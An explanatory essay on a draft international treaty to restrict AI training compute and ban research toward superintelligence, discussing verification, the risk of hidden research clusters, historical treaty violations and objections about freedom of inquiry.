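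A limit on training computation becomes less effective as training methods improve. By Epoch AI's estimate, training GPT-5 took about 66 times the computation that the draft treaty would allow. If better methods keep cutting the required computation 2.8-fold a year, a developer could train an equally capable model within the limit after about four years. The draft therefore also bans research that moves towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify, such as work on much more efficient training or on spreading a training run across many hidden machines. A strict limit on chips would also slow such progress, because researchers need computation to find out which methods work, but nobody knows by how much.

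Inspectors can find a large data centre from its chips and electricity use. Research is much easier to hide. Sixteen H100s running at a typical 40% of their maximum speed would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations, so a hidden cluster of that size is a poor way to train a banned model. But it could complete 10²² operations in about 18 days, enough to test many ideas on small models. At the prices in Solaiman and colleagues' estimate, the chips would cost about $400,000. Besides inspections, the drafters would use interviews with researchers, protection for whistleblowers and intelligence work.

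Past treaties give some reason to doubt that a ban on research would hold. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspectors, and then ran an enormous secret weapons programme. The MIRI draft provides for much more verification, but it also has to cover activities that are smaller and more ordinary than a weapons programme. A government that suspected cheating might secretly resume its own forbidden research, and countries outside the coalition could attract researchers whom the treaty had put out of work.

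Objections about freedom of inquiry would remain even if enforcement worked, because someone would have to decide in advance which ideas are too dangerous to investigate. Restrictions could also hold back more efficient training, which lowers costs and energy use and lets universities build models that only rich companies can afford today. Safety researchers might need permission too, because their discoveries sometimes make models more capable. Interviews and intelligence gathering could frighten people away from legal work that is close to banned research, and a government could use the same powers against scientists it disliked.

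Supporters can answer that societies already accept some secrecy about nuclear weapons, and that a narrow ban is a small sacrifice if the alternative may be extinction. That answer depends on how likely the catastrophe is, which AI researchers dispute, and on whether the ban could stay narrow. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement and that advances in AI could make it less effective. An official body would therefore have to keep revising the list of forbidden research. Its members would need to study the most dangerous new ideas, and the scientists best able to find the members' mistakes might not be allowed to see those ideas.
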